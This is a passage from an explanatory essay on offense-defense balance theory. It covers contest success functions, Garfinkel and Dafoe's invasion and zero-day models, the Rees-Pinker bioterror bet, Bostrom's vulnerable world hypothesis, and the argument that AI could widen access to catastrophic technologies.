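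An attacker with a poor plan needs more forces than one with a good plan, so the ratio partly measures the quality of the plan. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, mention the Battle of France in 1940. Germany put nearly all its tanks into ten divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France spread more of its tanks among infantry units. Both armies had tanks, so the technology alone doesn't explain why the German attack succeeded.

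Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argued that the balance between attack and defence depends mainly on strategic and tactical choices, and reported that this version of the theory outperformed the orthodox, technology-focused one. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. He found that technology occasionally favours attack or defence, but that beliefs about the balance have little effect on how likely war is.

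These objections count heavily against using a single number to describe a whole era, but they apply less to narrower questions, such as whether better tools for finding software flaws help attackers more than defenders. Even Lynn-Jones, who found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, recommended that scholars stop trying to define "the" balance and accept that different balances exist for different regions and pairs of states.

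### Contest success functions

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, took this narrower approach. They defined a balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and asked how it changes when both sides invest more. Their main tool is the contest success function, a formula giving an attacker's expected success from what attacker and defender each invest:

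E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures how well the attack goes. E[S] is the average value of S over many attempts. Depending on the conflict, S could be the area of land an army captures or the number of flaws a hacker can exploit. Investment could be money, capabilities such as armoured divisions, or the welfare each side gives up by investing.

Earlier definitions ruled out many possible forms of this function, apparently by accident. Lynn-Jones wrote in 1995 as though one ratio of spending decides the outcome at every scale, so that if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million must beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids this because it refers to what the defender has deployed. But under their definition, victory is still all or nothing, and certain once the attacker has spent enough. This describes a campaign of cyberattacks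 poorly, because such a campaign may partly succeed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace these definitions with two metrics. The first, ratio-for-success, starts from a chosen level of success, s:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

If the defender has invested $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million to expect success s, the value is one third. A higher value means an easier attack, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio.

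The second metric, success-from-a-ratio, fixes how much the two sides invest relative to each other and gives the result. If the defender invests r times as much as the attacker, then:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

With r = 1 the two sides invest equally, and the metric shows how well an attacker does against an equal opponent.

Both metrics can change as D grows, even when the technology and the ratio of spending stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a rise "offensive scaling" and a fall "defensive scaling". In "OD-scaling", growing investment by both sides first favours offence and later defence.

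Strategy and skill still matter, because they change an army's contest success function. The two authors account for them by making assumptions about how each side behaves, for example that both armies distribute their troops optimally. Their results therefore describe competent attackers facing competent defenders, and may not apply to a conflict in which one side is badly run.

### Armies and gaps in the line

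The first of their two main models concerns a ground invasion and draws on an idea from the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain density of troops along a front. Below that density, an attacker can concentrate its forces and break through at a weak point. Stephen Biddle and colleagues later built a model with several dozen parameters that also predicted OD-scaling.

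Garfinkel and Dafoe's version is much simpler. In their illustration, the border has ten points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker masses at a few points, but it can fit at most one unit of force at each, and it loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes.

With one unit of force on each side, the defender has only 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole force to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With three units each, the attacker strikes three points with one unit at each. It loses 0.6 units at each point and gets a total of 1.2 through. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 units at each point, and the attacker loses everything it sends, even at its maximum concentration.

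France's fortified Maginot Line left the border with Belgium uncovered, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. We can't check this, and strategy also influenced where France built the line, but the example shows why a wall around a whole border can be worth far more than twice as much as a wall around half of it.

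### Software flaws

The second model is more relevant to AI. It concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender is everyone with an interest in repairing the software, taken together. Both sides search the same software for flaws, and the attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds one the defender has missed.

The model assumes that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other side finds, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. One unit of effort produces one expected discovery. If the software contains N flaws, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

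E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term, min(N, A), is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which equals the attacker's effort up to the total number of flaws. The second term is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Because the two searches are independent, this is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker found. Multiplying the two terms gives the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows.

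Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching software that has ten flaws. At an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80% of the ten, which leaves 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of effort. Its last column gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day, assuming the number of flaws each side finds exactly equals its effort.

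| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

As both sides increase their effort equally, the attacker's expected number of zero-days rises and then falls, because a flaw the attacker finds adds to the number only if the defender has missed it, and a flaw the defender finds reduces the number only if the attacker had also found it. At an effort of 2, another unit of attack adds 0.8 zero-days and another unit of defence removes 0.2. At an effort of 8, attack adds 0.2 and defence removes 0.8. The two effects are equal at an effort of 5, where each side has found half the flaws and the number of zero-days peaks. With equal effort, the peak comes at this halfway point however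 many flaws there are, and the attacker then expects to hold a quarter of all the flaws as zero-days.

Ratio-for-success stops rising and starts to fall at the same point. Suppose the attacker wants one zero-day on average. If the defender puts in 2 units, the attacker needs 1.25, so the ratio is 1.6. Against 5 units the attacker needs 2, and the ratio is 2.5. Against 8 units it needs 5, and the ratio is 1.6 again. If the defender puts in more than 9 units, no amount of effort by the attacker is enough.

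The last column of the table is less encouraging for defenders. With equal effort, the attacker has no zero-days only if both sides have found exactly the same flaws, which is very unlikely until the defender has found nearly all of them. If one zero-day is enough to do the damage, raising the effort from 5 to 8 hardly helps the defender, although the expected number of zero-days falls by more than a third. Some attacks need more than one zero-day. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four in Windows.

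### Why more of the same can shift the balance

New technology can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks, or change how well existing forces perform, as the machine gun did. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that scholars have neglected a third effect, that technology can increase how much each side invests. This matters especially for AI because running another copy of a program often costs very little. If a tool lets each side search code ten times as fast, that counts in the model as a tenfold increase in effort.

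So AI could move both sides along the curve without any superhuman ability. Thousands of copies of an AI that searches for flaws no better than an ordinary programmer would be enough. The model also gives no general reason to think that cheaper labour favours attackers, since raising effort from 2 to 5 helps them but raising it from 5 to 10 severely hurts them. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a commentary by the same two authors published by the Center for a New American Security, called it an open question which side uses of AI such as drone swarms would favour.

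The two sides may not gain equally. If only the attacker's effort rises from 2 to 8, its expected zero-days rise from 1.6 to 6.4, whereas the same increase in only the defender's effort cuts them to 0.4. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak computer security, points out that most stages of a cyberattack used to require skilled people. Replacing them with AI could produce far more attacks, and organisations slow to adopt the same tools for defence would not get a matching benefit.

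### When to expect the turn

The invasion and software models give the same pattern for the same reason. In both, the attacker first exploits gaps, and the defender eventually covers so much that few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise this to any attack that can come through a number of separate points, such as stretches of a border or flaws in a program. They state four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

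- Local defence superiority: if the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level, the attacker is likely to have enough of an edge at one point or more to achieve something significant there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, but something significant if it succeeds at any one of them.

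With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. Gap exploitation and aggregative success imply that it achieves something at some intermediate level of investment. Once the defender has saturated every point, local defence superiority makes the attack fail at each of them, and by aggregative success the whole attack fails. The attacker's success must therefore rise and later fall as investment grows. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that doesn't meet one of them might still show the pattern. They also don't determine how much investment is needed before success starts to fall, which could be more than any defender can afford.

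Missile defence probably fails on defensive saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its target, and each missile that gets past has a chance Q of hitting the ship, then the expected number of hits is:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A and D are the numbers of missiles and interceptors. Suppose P is 80%, Q is 50%, and the ship fires one interceptor at each missile. Ten missiles produce an average of one hit and 100 produce ten, so hits increase when both sides' numbers grow together. To saturate the defence, the ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but these would get in one another's way and might destroy each other, and real ships have limited space for missiles. The authors conclude that growth in missile numbers probably favours the attacker at every scale.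 A defender could still respond by spending disproportionately more. Three interceptors for each of the 100 missiles would reduce the expected hits to 0.4.

Defence against drone swarms is similar in that defending drones try to stop attacking drones before they reach the target, but drones can hover in one place, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. These abilities make it more plausible that defenders could fill the airspace around a target, although Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. They analysed only the case in which defending drones are the main protection, so their analysis doesn't cover the jamming and nets that armies have used against drones in Ukraine.

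They left attacks with pathogens to future work, along with phishing, blockades, aerial bombing and various forms of terrorism. This is a large omission for anyone worried about catastrophe. Defending a population may differ from defending a border or a program, and determining whether disease meets the four conditions requires biological evidence.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The software model is simple enough that we can see what happens when its assumptions change.

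If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender gains. In the extreme case, they find flaws in the same order, and an attacker who puts in no more effort than the defender never gets a zero-day. Overlap could also be lower than chance if attackers deliberately search where defenders don't. With an effort of 5 each and no overlap, the attacker would have five zero-days instead of 2.5.

Evidence about human searchers suggested that they seldom find the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers are unlikely to have found it too, which would make searching for flaws a poor form of defence. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND later studied over 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. *Report Watch Vol. II*, a digest from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that these flaws lasted a long time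 and that different parties seldom found the same one, which suggests that offence has the advantage.

But the model also predicts rare overlap when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws. If software has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the expected overlap is a tenth of a flaw. The RAND evidence therefore fits the early part of the curve and doesn't rule out that far more effort would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that highly optimised automated tools may overlap more in what they find than people working in their own ways do. If so, automation would help defenders even before the curve turns. They suggest using data on how much different tools' findings overlap to test whether this benefit outweighs the attacker's early gain from scale.

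Programmers keep changing software, and each change can introduce new flaws, which helps the attacker. Suppose every release replaces the old code and brings ten new flaws, and each side can put in five units of effort before the next release. The attacker then gets 2.5 zero-days from every release, indefinitely, and the defender never reaches the part of the curve where it wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find the large majority of flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. Whether they can depends as much on how programmers write software as on how well defenders search it.

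The general model also has only one round, in which both sides make all their investments at once. The authors expect that adding more rounds would usually leave the pattern intact, but they had not explored this in depth. Timing can affect the harm done. If both sides put in five units of effort and then another five, the attacker ends with no zero-days, the formula's result for an effort of 10, but it has an expected 2.5 between the rounds. If it can steal a secret or destroy a machine in that time, the defender's later success doesn't undo the damage. If the attacker needs months to prepare, additional rounds may favour the defender, who has more chances to find the flaw before anyone uses it.

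The most important assumption may be that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. A company may take months to release a repair, and some users never install it. Suppose the defender repairs only a fraction p of the flaws it finds. With equal effort x, the number of flaws the attacker can use becomes x × (1 − px/N). If p is 80% and N is 10, this number peaks a little later, at an effort of about 6, and the attacker still has two usable flaws after a complete search. If p is 50%, the number rises to five and stays there however hard both sides search, because the defender no longer has local superiority at the flaws it knows about.

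Some defenders also have a reason not to repair the flaws they find, because a government can keep a flaw secret and use it against its rivals. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models this choice as a game between states and finds that mutual defence is not a stable equilibrium, meaning that at least one state would do better by abandoning it. The result holds under a range of assumptions, including about how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's collective defender repairs every flaw it discovers, which is an optimistic assumption about how governments behave.

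The paper also tests diminishing returns, in which flaws get harder to find as the search goes on, and reports that reasonable versions of this assumption don't change the basic mechanism. The turn could still come much later if there are more flaws. With 1,000 instead of ten, and nothing else changed, each side needs an effort of 500 to reach it. Usually nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a better tool will take defenders past the turn.

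### Whether easier attack always leaves states worse off

Bressler and colleagues challenge the view, which Jervis's account seems to imply, that every shift towards offence is bad. They model two identical states that each decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The chance of victory is given by a contest success function, which depends on both sides' arms and a parameter for the offence-defence balance. The winner of a war eliminates the loser, takes over its territory and no longer needs an army.

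In the model, the welfare of states is U-shaped as offence gets stronger. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is seldom worthwhile and a small army is enough to keep the peace. As offence gets stronger, each state has to spend more to deter the other, so welfare falls even though there is no war. Eventually deterrence fails and war becomes the only equilibrium.

Once offence has the advantage and war results, making attack even easier improves the outcome. Having a slightly larger army matters less than being the one to attack, so each side commits fewer of its resources. Wars also end sooner. The model treats a war as a series of operations, any of which can end in stalemate. When neither offence nor defence has the advantage, the chance of stalemate is 50%, so a war takes two operations on average. If defence is strong enough to raise that chance to 10 in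 11, the average rises to 11 operations. Strong defence is still the best case overall because it usually prevents war. The worst case is a balance near the middle, which leads to heavy spending on arms and to long, destructive wars when war occurs.

Bressler and colleagues support this with the history of Japan, where warlords fought for over a century partly because castles were so hard to take. Siege cannon and permanent armies then made conquest feasible, and the country was at peace for most of the next two and a half centuries. But they warn that leaders often overestimate how well an attack will go. Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 expected quick victories over the Soviet Union and Iran, but both wars lasted years. Bressler and colleagues also point out that states could gain the benefits of conquest without war by uniting voluntarily.

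The upward part of the U disappears if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth it. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and think it may hold for much of the world today because of nuclear weapons. States would then have no reason to attack each other even if AI made attack much easier, though effective missile defences could weaken this restraint. The model leaves out accidental nuclear war and the harm a nuclear war would do to other countries.

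Their argument does not apply to small groups. In the model, easier conquest can benefit states because the winner governs what it has taken and stops paying for an army. A successful terrorist attack does not leave the attacker in charge of any territory, and everyone still has to guard against the next attack.

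## The argument that a destructive enough tool is sufficient, 2000 to 2024

The models in the previous section mostly describe states, which have territory to lose. The idea that a few people with a destructive enough tool could endanger everyone developed separately, among technologists and philosophers. Its first versions did not require AI to supply the tool.

### Joy and knowledge-enabled destruction

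Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the magazine Wired. In the twentieth century, he wrote, nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually been large. He thought the genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics of the twenty-first century would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

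Joy was even more worried about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself, and then the harm would no longer depend on how much the attacker could make. He knew runaway copying well from 25 years of work on computer networks, where it could at worst disable machines. In the physical world, it might damage the biosphere.

As an example of someone with the motive, Joy cited Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote. Joy was anticipating most of the later argument about access, since Kaczynski already wanted to kill but lacked the expertise to do so on a larger scale.

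The same essay discusses robots that surpass humans and might displace them, as better-adapted species have displaced others. Joy treated this danger and a plague engineered by one embittered biologist as part of one problem, although only the first depends on machines that surpass humans.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention. This precedent is weaker than he suggested, since the Soviet Union expanded its programme after joining the convention. Joy expected that compliance would be harder to check for commercial technologies than for military ones.

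A reply in *The Invisible Future* grouped Joy with Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had warned about nuclear technology without being enemies of science. Joy thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build products molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

According to Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID*, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, first wrote about biological hazards in 2002. He later offered a wager with a deadline on Long Bets, a website for public bets about the distant future, and fervently hoped to lose. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017.

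*Wuhan wager*, a December 2024 Spectator article by the science writer Matt Ridley, gives the terms of the bet. The stake was $400, payable to charity. Rees would win if one incident of bioterror or "bioerror" caused at least a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead.

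Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He feared organised terrorists, but also "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. He thought governments would enforce any regulations about as well as they enforce drug laws.

Pinker pointed to the historical record, in which known biological attacks had killed very few people. The one that made the most people ill, a religious group's poisoning of 751 people in Oregon in 1984, killed nobody. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would see bombings and sabotage daily. He also thought people overestimate the risk of disasters they can easily imagine and give pessimists too much credit for being serious.

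Covid-19 began within the period and soon passed a million casualties. Whether the pandemic counted depended on where the virus came from, and Rees and Pinker had not agreed on how to decide that. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) explains that neither had expected events to be so ambiguous. In 2022 they agreed to use the criterion from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

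The outcome of the bet is almost no evidence about biological risk, because it was decided by the fact that most of the eleven agencies had taken no position. By then both men leaned towards a laboratory origin for the virus. Rees told The Spectator that the odds had shifted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. Fortune (2024) reported in the same month that there was still no consensus. Most agencies and scientists believed the virus had spread from animals, but a US congressional panel had just endorsed the laboratory theory after a two-year investigation.

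If the virus escaped from a laboratory, Rees would have been right about error, but the escape would not confirm his fear of the lone individual, because the people responsible would have been trained scientists at a well-equipped institute who meant no harm. If the virus came from animals, the pandemic still showed how much damage a self-spreading agent can do, though Pinker had never denied that.

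### Bostrom's urn and the easy bomb

Joy and Rees worried about particular technologies, while Bostrom asked in 2019 whether technological progress itself might lead to disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't uninvent a technology.

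Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines a world in which Szilard realises that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This is impossible, but Bostrom uses it to ask what a government could do if it were possible.

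Secrecy is the first option to fail. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and every explanation spreads the secret. If the US government bans nuclear physics, unemployed physicists will try to guess the reason, and some will guess correctly. Scientists abroad will discover the secret anyway. The remaining option is to confiscate the ingredients, but they are everywhere, and the political will to try would probably come only after several cities had been destroyed.

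In the optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns whenever civilisation recovers. The real world avoided both outcomes because fissile material is hard to make. That difficulty was not the result of any policy, and nobody could have known about it in 1933.

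Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the story. If technological development continues, it holds, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
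- Limited global governance: the world has no dependable way to solve high-stakes problems between states.
- Diverse motives: many people and governments pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation if they could.

Even well-run countries have the first feature, since they all forbid murder but don't prevent every case. A society can tolerate that failure rate when a murderer can kill only a few people, but not when one can destroy a city.

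Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage they could do. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could release something that killed billions with the same effort, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. The attackers also don't have to cooperate. In "easy nukes", nobody could ruin civilisation alone, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city for their own reasons.

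He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today. He offers no survey or crime data for this guess.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers, for example through better mental health care, would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need one attacker or thousands. If the required number could fall anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, then halving the number of willing attackers reduces that group by only 0.3 of a power of ten. Only technologies whose required number falls within that band, which is 5% to 10% of the range, would become safe.

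A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors stronger reasons to cause destruction, even if destruction becomes no easier. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged a surprise attack because enough of them would survive to retaliate. If a new technology had made them easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and both sides would have known this. Bostrom notes that progress in sensors, drones and AI already threatens to weaken deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

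Type-2b covers harm from many people who each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a world in which ordinary emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Most of the people contributing to the disaster would be pursuing everyday comforts.

Type-0 is a disaster that nobody foresaw, caused by a technology that responsible people would have chosen to use. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release six megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would contribute nothing. An earlier calculation had concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom writes that humanity was lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one.

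The types call for different remedies. Better policing could stop a lone bomber but would do little about two governments that each fear the other. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but he doubts this is enough where defence is much harder than attack. He argues that general protection would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

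As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Building it would take years, but a discovery might leave only days to respond, so he considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that a future government could use it to impose tyranny.

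### Hanson's objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom's work, replied to an early version of the paper. He first objected to a claim that Bostrom does not make, the warning, common in the technology world, that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, aircraft and computers. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

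He added two observations in support. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, had looked at an index of weapons' lethality, which rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

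A commenter on Hanson's post objected that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build, so cost per unit of lethality is an incomplete measure of what a small group can achieve. The measure is still useful evidence against the idea that destruction has been getting steadily easier, but it is much weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns inventions nobody has made yet. Such inventions don't appear in past data, just as a chart of nuclear destruction drawn in 1940 would have been flat at zero.

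Hanson also objects to Bostrom's remedy, stronger governance. Bostrom wrote that he would say almost nothing about its downsides, partly because people already know them well. Hanson thinks that anyone who looks for new reasons to want more governance should also look for new dangers in it. He cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, and worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

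If worldwide surveillance removed a 1% risk of devastation but created a 2% risk of permanent tyranny, to use invented numbers, it would probably be a mistake even if the original danger were real. Bostrom accepts that a full assessment must include such risks, and he mentions that a world government captured by a bad ideology would have no rival to correct it. So on this point he and Hanson disagree less about the danger than about what it justifies. Hanson's priority is to improve how governance works, so that a society could have more of it with less harm.

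### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks what sort of claim Bostrom's hypothesis is. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that could cause catastrophic damage and that governments could hardly control. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to find anything that makes its own end nearly inevitable, even with today's weak governance. He suspects that most people who work on technology assume the friendly version without having argued for it.

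Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way. Someone could refute the friendly hypothesis by inventing a cheap technology that wipes everyone out, but then no one would be left to learn from the result. Several centuries without a black ball would be consistent with both hypotheses, because they concern every technology that people might ever develop.

Nielsen's best argument for taking the vulnerable version seriously is a thought experiment about an imaginary planet. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, but once they learn enough chemistry, one of them could light the sand. Magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows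 how a world could be vulnerable for reasons its inhabitants don't yet understand, and how learning more could expose them to the danger.

A common objection is that if such a catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened naturally. Nielsen answers that nature produces arrangements of matter at random and has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, whereas a person who understands the subject can search directly for a dangerous one.

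Nielsen also corrects his earlier view that the laws of physics alone determine whether a world is friendly or vulnerable, because defences matter too. Whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have, and whether a fire destroys a city depends on building materials and fire brigades. He recommends considering the hypothesis on its own merits before asking what it implies about superintelligence.

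### The arithmetic of access

The step from "a few people would do it" to "somebody will do it" is a calculation. Suppose n people are able to use a destructive tool. Each of them tries in a given year with probability p, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Any one person causes a disaster that year with probability pq, and doesn't with probability 1 − pq. If people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − pq) multiplied by itself n times. The yearly risk of at least one disaster is therefore:

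1 − (1 − pq)^n

The table uses p = one in a million and q = 0.1. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a real weapon of this kind.

| People able to use the tool | Expected disasters a year | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

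While the risk is small, it grows in proportion to the number of able people, and it levels off only when a disaster has become likely. The tool, its users and their motives stay the same from the first row to the last, so wider access can be dangerous on its own. Bostrom makes the general point that when people can each take an action without anyone's permission, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows.

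The first number to question is p, the chance that a person acts in a particular year. Its value of one in a million resembles Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual, but he was estimating the share of people who belong to that group. If a member acts once in 20 years on average, p falls to one in 20 million, and ten million able people then produce a yearly risk of about 5%.

Independence is also doubtful, because attackers using the same untested tool would share its defects. Suppose q = 0.1 means a 10% chance that the tool works for everyone and a 90% chance that it works for no one. Ten million able people would still make about ten attempts a year, but the risk would be 10% over one year and also over ten, since repeating a method that can't work doesn't add risk. For a thousand people the change makes no visible difference, so the independence assumption matters most where the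 estimated risk is highest.

Attackers may also imitate each other. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack, the idea would be on everybody's mind. Attempts would then cluster, so the same average number would mean more quiet years and some terrible ones.

The formula treats experts and newcomers alike, although they probably differ in motive and skill. If newcomers succeeded once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in ten, ten million of them would produce a yearly risk of 1%, which is still a hundred times the risk from a thousand experts. If they were also ten times as likely to try, perhaps because they had no career to lose and no colleagues to notice, the risk would be nearly 10%. But experts could instead be more likely to try, because they have more opportunity. If the FBI identified the right man, an expert sent the anthrax letters.

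The formula also treats defence as fixed. To hold the risk from ten million people at the level for a thousand, defenders would have to reduce q from one in ten to one in 100,000. They could manage with a smaller reduction in q if they also reduced n, for example by restricting a material. Governments have usually tightened controls after a shocking attack, so the ten-year column is probably too pessimistic for any tool whose first use leaves society able to respond. This reasoning does not apply to a tool that could devastate civilisation in one use.

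Finally, the formula leaves out the size of each disaster. If one attack a year killed a million people, ten years of attacks would kill ten million, less than 1% of the deaths that Bostrom's threshold requires. The 63% is therefore a risk of civilisational devastation only if a single successful attack is enough to cause it. The "easy nukes" scenario passes the threshold through the number of attacks, because almost everyone alive could carry one out. With 8 billion people and the same p and q, the expected number of destroyed cities is 800 a year.

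### The catastrophic tools argument, premise by premise

AI enters this calculation as something that could increase n, and perhaps q. AI Impacts published its version of the argument in 2024, with Katja Grace as the main author. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There appear to be technologies other than AI that would endanger humanity if somebody developed them.
2. AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies.
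3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. Therefore, AI development poses an existential risk to humanity.

The first premise is empirical, but people can only partly check it. AI Impacts mentions engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology, with nuclear weapons as the precedent, and infers that there are probably other dangers nobody has thought of. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can threaten civilisation, but they are weaker evidence that a technology could kill everybody.

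Researchers can test premises two and three by comparing how fast a laboratory works with and without AI, and by giving novices a harmless version of a difficult task to see whether AI helps them finish it. Much depends on how large an effect "markedly" means. An AI that helps 1% more people succeed would barely change the table above, while one that multiplies the number of people who can succeed by a thousand would change it greatly.

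The conclusion follows from the premises only if somebody also uses the technology or loses control of it, and defences fall behind. AI Impacts lists the objection that developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use highly likely. The nuclear record supports this, since states have built tens of thousands of warheads and used two in war. But those warheads belonged to a few governments with a great deal to lose, and the objection gets weaker as the number of owners grows.

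AI Impacts also separates four versions of the argument, which depend on different facts.

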